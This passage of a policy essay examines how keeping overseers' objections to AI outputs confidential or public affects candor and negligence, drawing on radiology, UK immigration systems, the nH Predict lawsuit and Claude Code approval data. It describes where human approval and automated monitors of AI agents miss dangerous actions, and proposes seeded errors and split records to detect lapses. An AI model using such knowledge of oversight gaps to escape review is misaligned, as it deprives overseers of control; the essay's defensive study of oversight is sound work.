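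Such a committee does best if members with poor information admit it and defer to someone who knows more. But an outsider who sees the admission learns which member is less able. In the laboratory, transparency made people worse at sharing information and voting, and committees' error rates differed sharply from those under secrecy. Participants still revealed more than the theory predicted, so some people were honest even when it hurt their reputation.

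This experiment supports the candor hypothesis more directly than most of the hospital evidence, because the researchers controlled who saw what and knew which decision was correct. It also shows that less open discussion can lead to more wrong decisions, which the Federal Reserve transcripts couldn't show. But as in the reputational models, participants didn't have to work for their information, so the experiment could detect transparency's harm to honesty but not much of any increase in effort it might produce.

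### Signing a review

Medical journals have tested transparency on peer reviewers, who do have to put in effort to write down what is wrong with someone else's paper. Traditionally, the editor knows who wrote a review but the author doesn't, so reviewers have confidentiality but not true anonymity.

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, in effect created a seeded case by adding eight weaknesses to a paper, which they sent to 420 reviewers for the British Medical Journal (BMJ). The 221 who responded found about two on average. They evidently had trouble detecting the weaknesses, and asking them to sign their reports instead of keeping their names confidential made no difference to how many they found.

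Three later trials looked at ordinary submissions:

| Trial | What changed | Quality of reviews | Willingness to take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999), at the BMJ | Author learned the reviewer's name | No real difference (3.09 with names, 3.06 without, out of 5) | 35% declined if asked to sign, 23% if not |
| Walsh, Rooney and colleagues (2000), at the British Journal of Psychiatry | Reviewer signed | Higher when signed | 76% agreed to sign |
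| van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010), at the BMJ | Signed review might appear online | No real difference | 55% declined to join the trial |

Signing did not make reviews noticeably worse in any of these trials, which counts against a strong version of the candor hypothesis. In the psychiatry trial, signed reviews were more courteous and took longer to write, but reviewers who signed were also more likely to recommend publication. They may have been fairer, or reluctant to reject a paper under their own name. The 1999 BMJ trial found no such shift in recommendations.

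Many people avoided the question of signing by declining to review. The psychiatry trial compared only reviewers who had already agreed to sign, so its results don't show what reluctant reviewers would have written. A radiologist on duty has to read the scan but can usually decline to comment on the AI in writing. If naming the author affects these comments as it does journal reviews, a hospital would get fewer of them with no obvious drop in quality, and could easily overlook the missing ones.

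Editors also judged quality by reading the reviews, but usually nobody knows how many flaws a paper has, so a polite, detailed review can score well even if it misses a fatal error.

### Why the experiments disagree

Whether observation helps seems to depend on who is watching, what they can see, and whether they can check it against a right answer.

| Who is watching | What they see | Can they check it? | Likely effect |
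|---|---|---|---|
| Juror | One harmful decision and the AI's advice | Yes, in hindsight | Pressure to agree with the AI |
| Employer choosing whom to rehire | Accuracy and use of the AI | Yes | More overrides, lower accuracy |
| Experimenter in a flight simulation | Accuracy or overall performance | Yes | Fewer automation errors |
| Outsider judging a committee | Votes, and sometimes discussion | Yes | Less shared information, worse decisions |
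| Author of a journal article | The reviewer's name and criticisms | Only partly | Similar quality, fewer willing reviewers |

Almog's workers became less accurate when their evaluator was shown a number describing their behavior, even though the evaluator could also see exactly how accurate each worker was. Prat expected visible actions to do less harm when results are visible too, but visible results did not prevent the harm in Almog's experiment. The flight simulation, in which accountability helped, held people accountable for their performance and accuracy but did not score them on how often they followed the aid.

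Whether people tend to agree or disagree with the AI then depends on who will judge them. Jurors hear about an AI that was right and a doctor who ignored it, so agreement looks safe. Disagreement looks impressive to employers and colleagues, who wonder whether someone who always agrees is contributing anything. A radiologist has to worry about both audiences, and the net effect could differ between hospitals or even between scans. The prospect of a jury probably matters more when a missed finding could kill someone, while the head of department's opinion might matter more on a routine scan.

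A reform that reduces blame can also make radiologists easier to monitor. Mock jurors assigned less blame when a radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. Almog's workers followed the same sequence, which made each switch to the AI's answer easy to count. A hospital that adopts double reading to protect its radiologists in court would therefore create an exact record of how often each one switches to the AI's answer. If managers can read that record, some radiologists may stick to a wrong first impression.

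None of these experiments varied who could read the objections of professionals overseeing an AI at work. A trial registered in April 2026, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, examines how accountability for an AI's errors affects how much people rely on its forecasts, but it is due to run until December 2027.

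## What records from deployed AI systems have exposed

The researcher decides who sees a disagreement in an experiment, but at work the employer or the software maker decides, and outsiders often find out only when somebody complains, sues or investigates. Enough is known about four systems to compare them. Two belong to the UK Home Office, which is in charge of immigration. These two are closer to databases with rules than to modern AI, but staff still have to decide whether to trust their output.

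| System | What the record contains | Who can read it | Cost of disagreeing | How outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPIC (UK immigration cases) | Decision, time, staff ID, reasons for rejecting | Everyone who uses the service | A written explanation | Freedom of information request |
| Helios (UK border watch lists) | Staff reports of wrong information | At first, a team that couldn't correct it | No proper way to report | Regulator's investigation |
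| nH Predict (US health insurance) | Staff evaluations, pay and discipline | The employer, and now the plaintiffs' lawyers | Discipline, the plaintiffs allege | Lawsuit |
| Claude Code (software development) | Approvals and rejections of the AI's actions | The vendor, at least as totals | Time spent reading | The vendor published figures |

These four cases show what can go wrong but not how often, because an insurer whose staff check carefully and object freely gives people little reason to sue. The cases also differ in how much has been proved. A regulator has found the Home Office at fault over Helios, but no court has decided whether the allegations about nH Predict are true.

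### Rejections that need an explanation

IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) recommends which immigration cases staff should act on next. The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection and freedom of information regulator, that IPIC applies rules, is "not trained" and makes no decisions. A member of staff considers each recommendation and accepts or rejects it. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the department also said that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones.

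The Home Office's *Returns Preparation 2 Service Reference Manual* (2023) shows that IPIC users must explain why they reject a recommendation or put a case on hold, but not why they accept a recommendation. The manual was written for managers in one of the services that use IPIC, and the campaign group Privacy International has published a redacted copy. To accept a recommendation, a user clicks "Accept" and then "Submit", which confirms that they have recorded any updates in the main casework system. To reject one, they click "Reject", tick at least one reason, explain it in writing and click "Confirm". They should also update other systems where needed, so that IPIC doesn't recommend the same person again. To put a case on hold, they must give a reason and an explanation.

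The Home Office has a good reason to ask for explanations, because they help it find faults in the rules and the data, which the radiology format's bare rejections can't do. But explanations take time. Suppose a caseworker gets 60 recommendations in a day, 12 of them are unsuitable, and each explanation takes two minutes. Rejecting all 12 adds 24 minutes, which a caseworker who is running late could save by accepting them.

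The temptation to accept recommendations is limited, partly because accepting one does not start the immigration action. Staff still have to enter it in another system, so a caseworker who accepts an unsuitable case may only be postponing the work. The manual also requires users to check other Home Office systems before they decide.

IPIC's records make it much easier to identify people who object than people who don't look at the cases. Users can download a spreadsheet that shows the decision on each case, when it was made, the staff ID of the person who made it, the reasons they ticked for a rejection, and any later change to the decision. Everyone who uses IPIC in this service can open these reports, so a caseworker can find out which colleague rejected which case. None of the unredacted fields records how long anyone spent on a case.

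Neither the manual nor the notice suggests that a manager has punished anyone for rejecting recommendations too often. But the reports page shows how many recommendations staff have accepted and rejected under each rule, and whether those numbers are rising or falling. Managers can form a view about the right number without setting a target, and Almog's freelancers guessed at what their evaluator wanted even after being told it was accuracy.

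The ICO accepted the Home Office's account of how IPIC works, partly because the user guides supported it. But the ICO was deciding whether the department could lawfully withhold parts of the documents. The guides contain the department's instructions to caseworkers, so they are weak evidence of what caseworkers do in practice. The Home Office also checks its rules and data every year using a random sample. That could expose a bad rule, but it would expose rubber-stamping only if someone compared the sample with the caseworkers' decisions.

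### Objections with nowhere to go

Border staff had a more basic problem with Helios, the watch-list system the Home Office introduced on October 2, 2024. They couldn't correct a record themselves and had to report the mistake to whoever owned the original data, but the department had built no dedicated way to do so. Under the old system, a dedicated team had corrected wrong information in real time. The regulator, the ICO, published its findings in *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026).

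In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer correct the records. The Home Office also told staff not to include personal information when they reported a mistake, which made it virtually impossible to tell whose record was wrong. Meanwhile, officers wrongly detained people for extra checks because of inaccurate information. The department did not introduce even a temporary reporting system for border officers until October 25, 2025, more than a year after the launch.

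Those 87 requests, about nine a day, show that at least some border staff noticed errors and weren't too frightened to report them. The Home Office acknowledged that others may have reported nothing because they didn't know how. Anyone who judged Helios by the number of successful corrections would have wrongly concluded that its data contained very few errors.

The ban on personal information also shows a risk in designing confidential systems. It removed the traveler's identity, which somebody might need to fix the problem, much as NASA removed aircraft models from pilots' reports. Keeping or removing the reporting officer's name made no difference to whether anyone could act on the request.

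### A target that would leave evidence

nH Predict forecasts how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. In 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued, alleging that UnitedHealth used it to cut off care that patients still needed. The plaintiffs also allege that naviHealth expected employees to keep stays within 1% of the forecast and disciplined those who deviated.

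Optum, the part of UnitedHealth that includes naviHealth, told Becker's that qualified physicians decide what care is medically necessary and that naviHealth is not used to deny coverage (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). It describes nH Predict as a guide for planning a patient's recovery, based on factors such as mobility and cognition.

If the alleged target existed, it would only make sense as an average across patients, since 1% of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. A coordinator with 50 patients, each forecast to stay 20 days, could then exceed the combined forecast of 1,000 days by ten. If one patient needed all ten, the coordinator could give another patient extra time only by giving someone else less than forecast. Staff could still disagree with individual forecasts, but they could not act on a belief that the forecasts were generally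 too short, which is the disagreement a developer would most need to hear about.

An employer can't enforce such a target without comparing each person's cases with the forecasts. If naviHealth made these comparisons, they would be the plaintiffs' best evidence, but they would also show which employees had resisted. Keeping them from managers would protect those employees, whereas keeping them only from the court would protect the company and let its managers go on using them.

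In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to produce documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of post-acute care coordinators, including medical directors who make recommendations about such care (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The court refused to order production of the disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees, because courts require a compelling reason before they expose the personnel files of a whole class of workers. That rule protects employees' privacy, but in a case like this it can also hide how their employer treated them. The court limited that problem by ordering the records for the relevant jobs.

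The company had argued that nothing from before July 2019, when it started using nH Predict, was relevant. The court disagreed and ordered the staff records from November 2017 onwards. The plaintiffs can therefore compare the periods before and after the change, much as researchers did with the Federal Reserve's transcripts. It would support the plaintiffs' account if managers began judging coordinators by length of stay only after the company introduced the forecasts, but the software would look less important if they had always done so.

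The order also cites a US Senate investigation, which found that the insurer's denial rate for claims of this kind more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. Because the insurer started using the company and its software together, the figure can't separate the effect of the forecasts from that of new people and policies. The court has left the question of whether nH Predict decides coverage for later in the case.

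UnitedHealth objected that the work of its internal AI Review Board was irrelevant to a dispute about insurance contracts, but the court ordered the company to identify the board's members and hand over documents about their oversight of nH Predict. A member who had warned colleagues about the tool might now be glad of the record, unlike one who had approved it without asking questions. The court ruled on relevance, so it did not consider whether future boards would speak less freely, the worry that led an earlier judge to protect hospital committees in *Bredice*.

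Employees lose some privacy as well. According to Becker's, the company must supply names and contact details for the medical directors and coordinators involved in denying coverage to 300 members of the proposed class. These people may have to explain why they followed a forecast, even if their managers wanted them to. An overseer in that position would have been safer with a written objection on file, unless they had already lost their job over it.

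Almost three years after the families sued UnitedHealth, the two sides were still preparing their evidence. Hilton (2026) reported in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* that the company got an extra 30 days to produce tens of thousands of documents. At a hearing on September 1, the judge let the company amend its answer to the lawsuit and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026).

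### Approving a coding agent's commands

Software developers who supervise coding agents have much less to fear from disagreeing with them. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. A developer who refuses doesn't contradict a colleague or expose anyone to a malpractice suit. If fear were the main reason people accept AI outputs, developers should oversee these agents very well.

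In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic acknowledges that most are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that anyone was careless. A radiologist's low override rate is ambiguous in the same way. There was also a test with known right answers.

In a blog post, the software company Hyrax reports that people faced dangerous commands 1,053 times and caught them 143 times (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. These commands were in effect seeded cases, and the results are far more informative than the approval rate.

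Some of the misses may reflect ignorance, since a developer can read a command carefully and still not see what is wrong with it. But ignorance doesn't easily explain the decline from 17% to 5%, because people presumably didn't forget during the session how commands work. Unless the longer sessions involved different people or harder commands, developers probably stopped paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

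An approval rate is a poor measure of how well users catch dangerous commands. Suppose users approve or reject 100,000 commands, of which 100 are dangerous. If they do as well as the people in the test, they catch about 14. With an approval rate of 97%, they also reject nearly 3,000 harmless commands, perhaps because the agent has misunderstood the task. If they stopped noticing danger altogether but kept rejecting the harmless commands, their approval rate would rise only to 97.01%, too small a change for anyone monitoring it to detect the failure.

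Hyrax reports that developers reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve individual requests by reflex. That may well be right, and it fits the interviews in which developers said they couldn't critique every step. However, the rejection rates for plans and for individual requests measure different things. Developers may reject a safe plan because it isn't what they wanted, while most commands that carry out an approved plan ought to be acceptable. The 39% is good evidence that developers are willing to say no, but it doesn't show how many bad plans they miss.

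Anthropic responded by asking people less often. In auto mode, a classifier (a program that sorts commands into safe and unsafe) does most of the checking. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and did not get worse as sessions went on. For routine commands, it looks clearly better than a tired person.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish numbers that make human approval look bad. It sells the agent and reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. That doesn't make the test results wrong, but a company would have less reason to release figures that made its product look bad. Auto mode also changes the record, because there is no human decision to log when the classifier approves a command. Evidence about missed dangers then has to come from how the vendor's own program performs.

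Of the four systems, Claude Code provides the clearest evidence for the negligence hypothesis. The people in the test could object in two seconds with no obvious penalty, but they still let most of the dangerous commands through. Keeping their answers confidential would not have helped, and it might have done harm if it had also stopped Anthropic from counting them.

### What outsiders got to see

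In October 2023, someone asked the Home Office for information about IPIC, including its training materials. The department refused. It released redacted user guides on October 1, 2024, only after the requester had complained to the ICO and the ICO had issued a formal notice demanding a response. The ICO then allowed the remaining redactions.

In *Automated Discrimination*, a report for Open Rights Group, Chiusi (2026) calls IPIC opaque and accuses officials of routinely citing national security to block requests for information about immigration technology. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, so it is not a neutral source. For this request, the Home Office relied on a different exemption, which covers information that could harm immigration controls. It argued that people who knew how IPIC sorts cases could make their own cases look unimportant and avoid enforcement.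 The requester replied that those people would also need to know how much weight the system gives each factor and be able to change those factors.

The Home Office's argument is reasonable for the rules themselves, but not for the share of recommendations that caseworkers accept, because nobody could use a percentage to avoid attention. The software already counts acceptances and rejections for every rule, but the requester hadn't asked for those totals. The redacted manual shows only the form in which staff record their decisions, and the data in its example report is invented. Outsiders therefore know that a caseworker must explain a rejection, but they can't learn from the manual how many caseworkers ever do.

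The lawsuit over nH Predict could reveal much more, since the plaintiffs can demand records about particular employees and question those employees. But documents produced in discovery go first to the other side's lawyers, and the public may see only what appears in court filings. If the two sides settle, most of the evidence may never become public.

Both routes also give organizations a reason to keep fewer records. A company that reads the March order might decide not to record how often its staff depart from an algorithm's forecast. That would at least make it harder to punish them for disagreeing, but it would also make rubber-stamping easier to hide, because an organization can let people approve cases unread without measuring anything. A hospital would need a log of overrides to discipline radiologists for overriding its AI, but if it wanted them to sign off scans quickly, it could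 choose not to record how long they looked.

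## Arrangements that protect disagreement and still expose negligence

A hospital can disclose part of the record of a disagreement and keep the rest confidential. When a radiologist rejects a clot that the AI has marked on a scan, the record can include the decision, the reason, the radiologist's name, the time spent on the scan and, if the hospital plants errors to test its staff, a test score. A candid reason can get the radiologist into trouble, but it is poor evidence of whether anyone looked at the scan. Time and test scores are much better evidence, and keeping them confidential does little to protect radiologists who disagree honestly.

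### Open, closed or split

Team A sees errors and keeps quiet, while Team B doesn't look. The main options would affect them, and the people who depend on them, roughly as follows:

| | Full disclosure | Full privilege | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | Stays quiet | Speaks up if it mainly fears lawsuits | Speaks up if it trusts the promise |
| Team B | Easier to detect | Hidden from courts | Easier to detect |
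| Injured patient | Can get everything | Gets little beyond the chart | Gets decisions and times, but not protected reasons |
| Developer | Gets few candid reasons | Gets reasons only if the hospital risks sharing them | Gets reasons without names |

Full disclosure makes sense where people aren't afraid to object, which seems to be true of most developers who supervise coding agents. Little evidence supports full privilege, which still lets the head of department read everything. Splitting the record would keep the reasons for disagreement from both managers and courts, but let them see decisions and overall rates.

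There appears to be no trial of the split as a whole. One version, inferred from the evidence about its parts, would look like this:

| Layer | Who may read it | For how long | For what use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Clinicians, managers, regulators, the developer, the patient's lawyer | As long as the scan | Treatment, repairing the AI, lawsuits |
| Reason | An outside custodian, and the developer once names are gone | Until someone has dealt with the fault | Repairing and retraining the AI |
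| Name | Anyone entitled to open the chart; in the safety log, only the custodian | In the safety log, until follow-up questions are finished | Treatment, follow-up questions |
| Time spent | Managers as team figures; the patient's lawyer for that patient's scan | Until the deadline for suing has passed | Staffing, detecting neglect |
| Test score | Anyone for the team; the overseer and a trainer for one person | A year or two | Training, checking that oversight works |

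"Reason" should be defined narrowly, so that the protected layer holds only comments about the software, such as "it keeps marking motion artifacts as clots on this scanner". A court loses little without these comments, and the developer can't easily get them elsewhere. Reasons about the patient belong in the chart, where the next doctor can read them and a lawyer can ask for them. For example, Pozzi and colleagues describe an imaginary doctor who resists the AI's advice to give blood thinners partly because the patient has had bad experiences with them. They point out that clinicians have to be able to explain such choices to patients.

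A radiologist who is sued might want to show the jury a protected comment as evidence of careful thought. But if radiologists could choose whether to release their comments, jurors would suspect that any comment withheld was damaging. The federal patient safety privilege has the same problem, because it lets a hospital disclose a document if every provider identified in it agrees. A court could address this by barring lawyers from mentioning that an unreleased comment exists.

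Restricting who can read names isn't enough either. The chart identifies the radiologist, so a manager could open 500 charts and count the rejections by hand. The hospital also needs a rule against using the charts that way, and a log of searches to enforce it.

The open layers are useful only when combined. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking rejection rates together with the reasons for rejection and the time spent on reviews, and also reading individual cases. It warns that a high correction rate doesn't prove good oversight, and that people may file few objections because they are afraid or don't know how.

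### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act covers some of these layers but leaves most of the choices open. Its record-keeping rule, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. The rule doesn't expressly require a log to show whether an overseer accepted an output, why, or how long they took to decide. The only people a log must identify are those who verified a match in remote biometric identification, which recognizes people at a distance by features such as their faces.

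The human oversight rule on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires at least two people to verify a biometric match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and immigration. For other high-risk systems, it mainly covers what overseers must be able to do, such as interpret an output, stay aware of automation bias, override the AI and stop it. A system could meet those requirements even if nobody ever overrode it.

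The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists duties for organizations that use high-risk AI. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must keep the system logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially data protection laws, provide otherwise. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must tell its provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use.

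A rule that kept everything from the developer and the regulator would conflict with that last duty, but a hospital can report a dangerous fault without naming the radiologist who noticed it. Six months is a short time to keep a log in medicine. If an AI and a radiologist both miss a small tumor, it may be a year or more before the next scan reveals it, and the log could be gone by then.

None of these high-risk rules applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them weeks before the main start date of August 2, 2026:

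| High-risk system | New date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as biometric identification | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

Systems for public authorities that are already in use by then must comply by August 2, 2030, a deadline the postponement didn't change. Other systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The delay didn't change the wording of the three articles, but the same regulation lets the Commission limit some requirements for AI in regulated products if other EU product law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until August 2, 2027, to decide which requirements to limit. It could relax the rules on logging and oversight by design, but users' duties under Article 26 aren't among the requirements it can limit. A hospital could therefore still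 have to keep logs that contain less information.

Developers also lack most of the technical standards that would explain how to comply. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline.

### Using the logs to watch staff

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to these logs. A log that names a radiologist contains personal data about the radiologist as well as the patient. The employer must specify why it collects the data, can't reuse them for an incompatible purpose, and may keep no more than it needs. A hospital that introduced a log to find faults in its AI can't simply start using the log to rank radiologists.

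Under the GDPR, an employer could still declare from the start that it will evaluate staff, if it can show that the monitoring is necessary and proportionate. Consent usually isn't enough, because employees are rarely free to refuse.

The EU's Court of Justice made a distinction similar to the proposed split in a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S. A customer wanted to know who had looked at his data. The court held that he could learn when and why staff had looked at it, but not which employees had done so under the bank's instructions, unless he needed their names to exercise his rights.

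National law can go further. The GDPR lets member states write specific rules for employees' data. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act allows laws and collective agreements that are more favorable to workers than the Act itself. In Germany, works councils (elected employee representatives) have a say in introducing technology that can monitor staff. They could insist that the employer never use an override log for discipline. If a hospital bought AI software to evaluate radiologists from their logs, the AI Act would generally classify that software as high-risk too.

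Staff don't always welcome such records. For *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 practitioners about records kept to make algorithms accountable, and found evidence that employees resisted them. They note that these records often collect information about the people who use a system, which raises surveillance and privacy concerns. A radiologist who hears that a new log is "only for safety" has reason to ask for that promise in writing. US employers have more freedom to monitor staff, so an American hospital would probably have to put the promise in a contract or union agreement.

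### Planting errors

None of this reveals who isn't looking. For that, a hospital can use seeded cases.

Airports have tested screeners in a similar way for decades. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. Screeners who report it see a message that the threat was false, and those who let the bag through see a message that they missed it. Real bombs are so rare that an airport could otherwise wait years to learn whether its screeners would notice one.

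People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

Experts at work also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half of the patients had cancer, they missed 12%.

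These radiologists were looking for cancer, not checking an AI, but the result matters for anyone who oversees an accurate AI. A person can examine every scan and still miss what almost never appears, so some missed errors come from neither fear nor laziness. For the same reason, a hospital could get a flattering score without cheating by testing everyone in one afternoon with an error in every second case. Planted errors should be rare enough to feel like ordinary work, although a few extra may help keep people alert.

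*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends tracking how many seeded faults reviewers catch over time and comparing their override rate with the AI's measured error rate. It argues that someone who never overrides an AI with a known error rate above zero isn't reviewing, but that conclusion is unreliable when the reviewer has checked few outputs. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a perfect reviewer who checks 50 outputs has a 61% chance of finding nothing to override. After 300 outputs, the chance falls to 5%, and it is much more reasonable to suspect that a reviewer with no overrides isn't reviewing.

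The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as real ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed them. They would have scored well on a test made up of obvious crashes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording when a defect in an AI's work came to light, how serious it was, and whether a person had reviewed the work beforehand, which would usefully complement the planted errors. If a team catches 80% of planted errors but most of the serious natural errors turn up only after its review, the planted errors are too easy.

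Errors should be planted before any automated screening. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of its AI agents' work each week, and that people review about 50 of them. The verdicts on those 50 could all be excellent even though people read almost none of the other transcripts. If a company planted errors only in transcripts already selected for human review, it would learn nothing about what its monitors miss. A hospital that lets software decide which scans get a second look should also plant its errors before that stage.

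### Stopping a planted error before it does harm

The safest seeded case in radiology is an old scan with a known diagnosis, shown under an invented name with a wrong AI result. When the radiologist signs the report, the software keeps it out of the hospital's main system, reveals that the case was a test and displays the correct diagnosis. No patient is waiting for the result, so the worst outcome is a few wasted minutes.

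Radiologists may learn to recognize invented patients, who have no earlier scans and whom no doctor ever calls about. A hospital could instead alter the AI's result on a current patient's scan, but this is riskier. Hiding a real clot is more dangerous than adding a false one, because if the software failed to restore the real result, the patient would lose a warning that might have saved them. A sensible approach would be to use old scans for hidden findings, exclude urgent patients, and make the software hold every altered report until it has restored the real AI result.

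The safeguard itself needs testing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a test of an approval step becomes an incident if its failure can change the live system, so such tests belong in a contained environment. Its author had built an approval queue to reserve certain decisions for humans, and the queue failed its audit. For a coding agent, containment means that if someone approves a planted command to delete a database, the command runs on a copy with nothing valuable in it.

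The hospital also has to label planted errors and remove them afterwards. The IHE format would normally store the AI's result and the radiologist's verdict with the scan, so any planted errors left there could end up in the AI's official error rate or in the next version's training data.

### Why one channel isn't enough

Seeded cases measure how many known errors people report, but not why the rest go unreported. If Team A notices 40 of 50 planted errors and files 10, while Team B notices only 10 and files them all, both score 20%. A manager who criticized both teams for inattention would be right about Team B, but would probably make Team A report even less.

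A second channel can separate them. Suppose a hospital plants 50 errors on shifts when the head of department can see who objected, and 50 comparable ones on shifts when the names go only to an outside custodian. Chance decides which shifts are which, and staff know the rule in advance. An objection corrects the scan either way, so the change in confidentiality needn't affect patients' care. Team C, which looks carefully and speaks freely, is there for comparison:

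| Planted errors filed | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly, out of 50 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| 95% interval | 11–33% | 11–33% | 67–89% |
| Confidentially, out of 50 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| 95% interval | 67–89% | 11–33% | 67–89% |

The intervals show roughly how far each team's true rate could be from its score, given only 50 cases. Team A's two intervals are far apart, and the gap between its rates, probably between 42 and 72 percentage points, is very unlikely to be due to chance. Team B's scores show no gap, but the true difference could still be up to about 16 points in either direction. So the hospital could say that fear of an open record isn't Team B's main problem, but it couldn't rule out that some members are holding back.

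These numbers are good enough for judging a team but not a person. If ten radiologists share the 50 errors, each gets five. For a radiologist who catches four of them, the interval for the catch rate is 38% to 96%, which fits both a mediocre reader and a superb one.

The comparison assumes that the errors on open and confidential shifts are equally hard to spot, which is why they should be assigned at random, and that the overseers believe the promise of confidentiality. If Team A suspects that the head of department can get the names anyway, it will file 10 and 10 and look like Team B. A low score in both channels therefore means neglect, distrust or errors that were too hard to see. The time logs can help, because distrust alone wouldn't explain why a team opened each scan for only three seconds. The hospital could also check whether a team that has dealt with the custodian many times gets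 the same result.

A rise in the confidential channel is also ambiguous. In the small model of checking and speaking, cutting the penalty for objecting can lead people to start checking, so Team A's 40 might include errors it would never have noticed on an open shift. If people spend much longer on each scan during confidential shifts, closer checking probably explains part of the rise. Confidentiality has helped whether people are noticing more errors or only reporting more of the ones they notice.

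The hospital must also count objections to correct outputs, because anyone can catch all 50 planted errors by rejecting everything. In Almog's experiment, being watched led to more overrides and worse ones, so staff in a similar workplace might file more objections openly than confidentially.

Few radiologists would knowingly sign a wrong diagnosis to avoid an argument, so this test may find that they rarely hold back from rejecting the software's output. It could reveal more about whether they withhold comments on the software, since they can do that without harming their current patient.

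### Asking for reasons when people agree

Under IPIC's rule, immigration staff must give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one, which makes agreeing quicker. Requiring a reason for both would fix this, but if a radiologist accepts 2,000 outputs and each explanation takes 20 seconds, that adds about 11 hours of typing. Most of the explanations will also soon be reduced to a stock phrase such as "agree with AI".

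Sampling takes less time. The software could ask for an explanation of one acceptance in 20, chosen at random after the radiologist has clicked. That would take about 33 minutes per 2,000 outputs, and radiologists couldn't tell in advance which decisions they would have to explain. The question should be specific, such as which vessel the clot is in, so that someone who hasn't looked at the scan can't answer it. To avoid making acceptance easier than rejection, or the reverse, the software should ask for equally short explanations of rejections, or sample those too.

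*Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests another approach, in which reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. An acceptance is then more informative, because the record shows whether the reviewer had reached the same answer independently. The drawback, as with double reading, is that the record also shows exactly who changes their mind after seeing the AI's judgment. A hospital that uses this method should treat the first judgments the same way as reviewers' reasons and keep individual figures away from managers.

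### Gross negligence, falsification and injured patients

The US aviation reporting system excludes crimes and accidents from its protections, and a hospital would want similar exceptions for gross negligence and for falsification, such as when a clinician signs that they reviewed a scan they never opened. The gross negligence exception is risky because almost any mistake can look grossly negligent after a patient dies.

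An exception does less damage if it depends on conduct recorded in the open layers. If someone signed 40 reports without opening the images, an investigator can establish that from the log without reading any protected comments. Someone other than the person's manager should also decide whether to open a protected file, because the file may contain complaints about that manager.

A poor test score shouldn't trigger the exception by itself. Someone who catches 80% of planted errors on average will still miss at least three out of five about 6% of the time. In a department of 20 equally careful people, one would probably fail each round. Managers should hear about a person only after repeated failures over many cases, and retraining is a better first response than discipline.

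Injured patients have the strongest objection to any protection. Marietta Jones couldn't remember her fall, so her case depended on what somebody had written down. Under the split, the family of a patient who died after a missed clot could get the AI's finding, the radiologist's decision, how long the images were open, the AI's error rate and the team's test score. That is more than they would get under full privilege, and arguably more useful than a comment about the software. But in some cases the comment will matter most. If five radiologists had warned that the AI was mistaking clots for artifacts and the hospital did nothing, the family's claim is really against the hospital.

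One arrangement would protect the people who write warnings but not the institution that receives them. The family would be entitled to know that the hospital had received five warnings about this fault, when it received them, and what it did in response, but not who wrote them or how they were worded. A judge could check the originals in private. Hospitals would dislike this, and the evidence from Florida and New York suggests that some might respond by telling staff not to write warnings. A legal duty to maintain a reporting channel would make that harder.

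Radiologists can more easily trust a promise of confidentiality if its exceptions are narrow and written in advance. Letting judges release a comment whenever a patient's need seems great enough would be fairer in some cases, but a radiologist deciding what to write can't predict what a judge will decide years later.

### Who keeps the names

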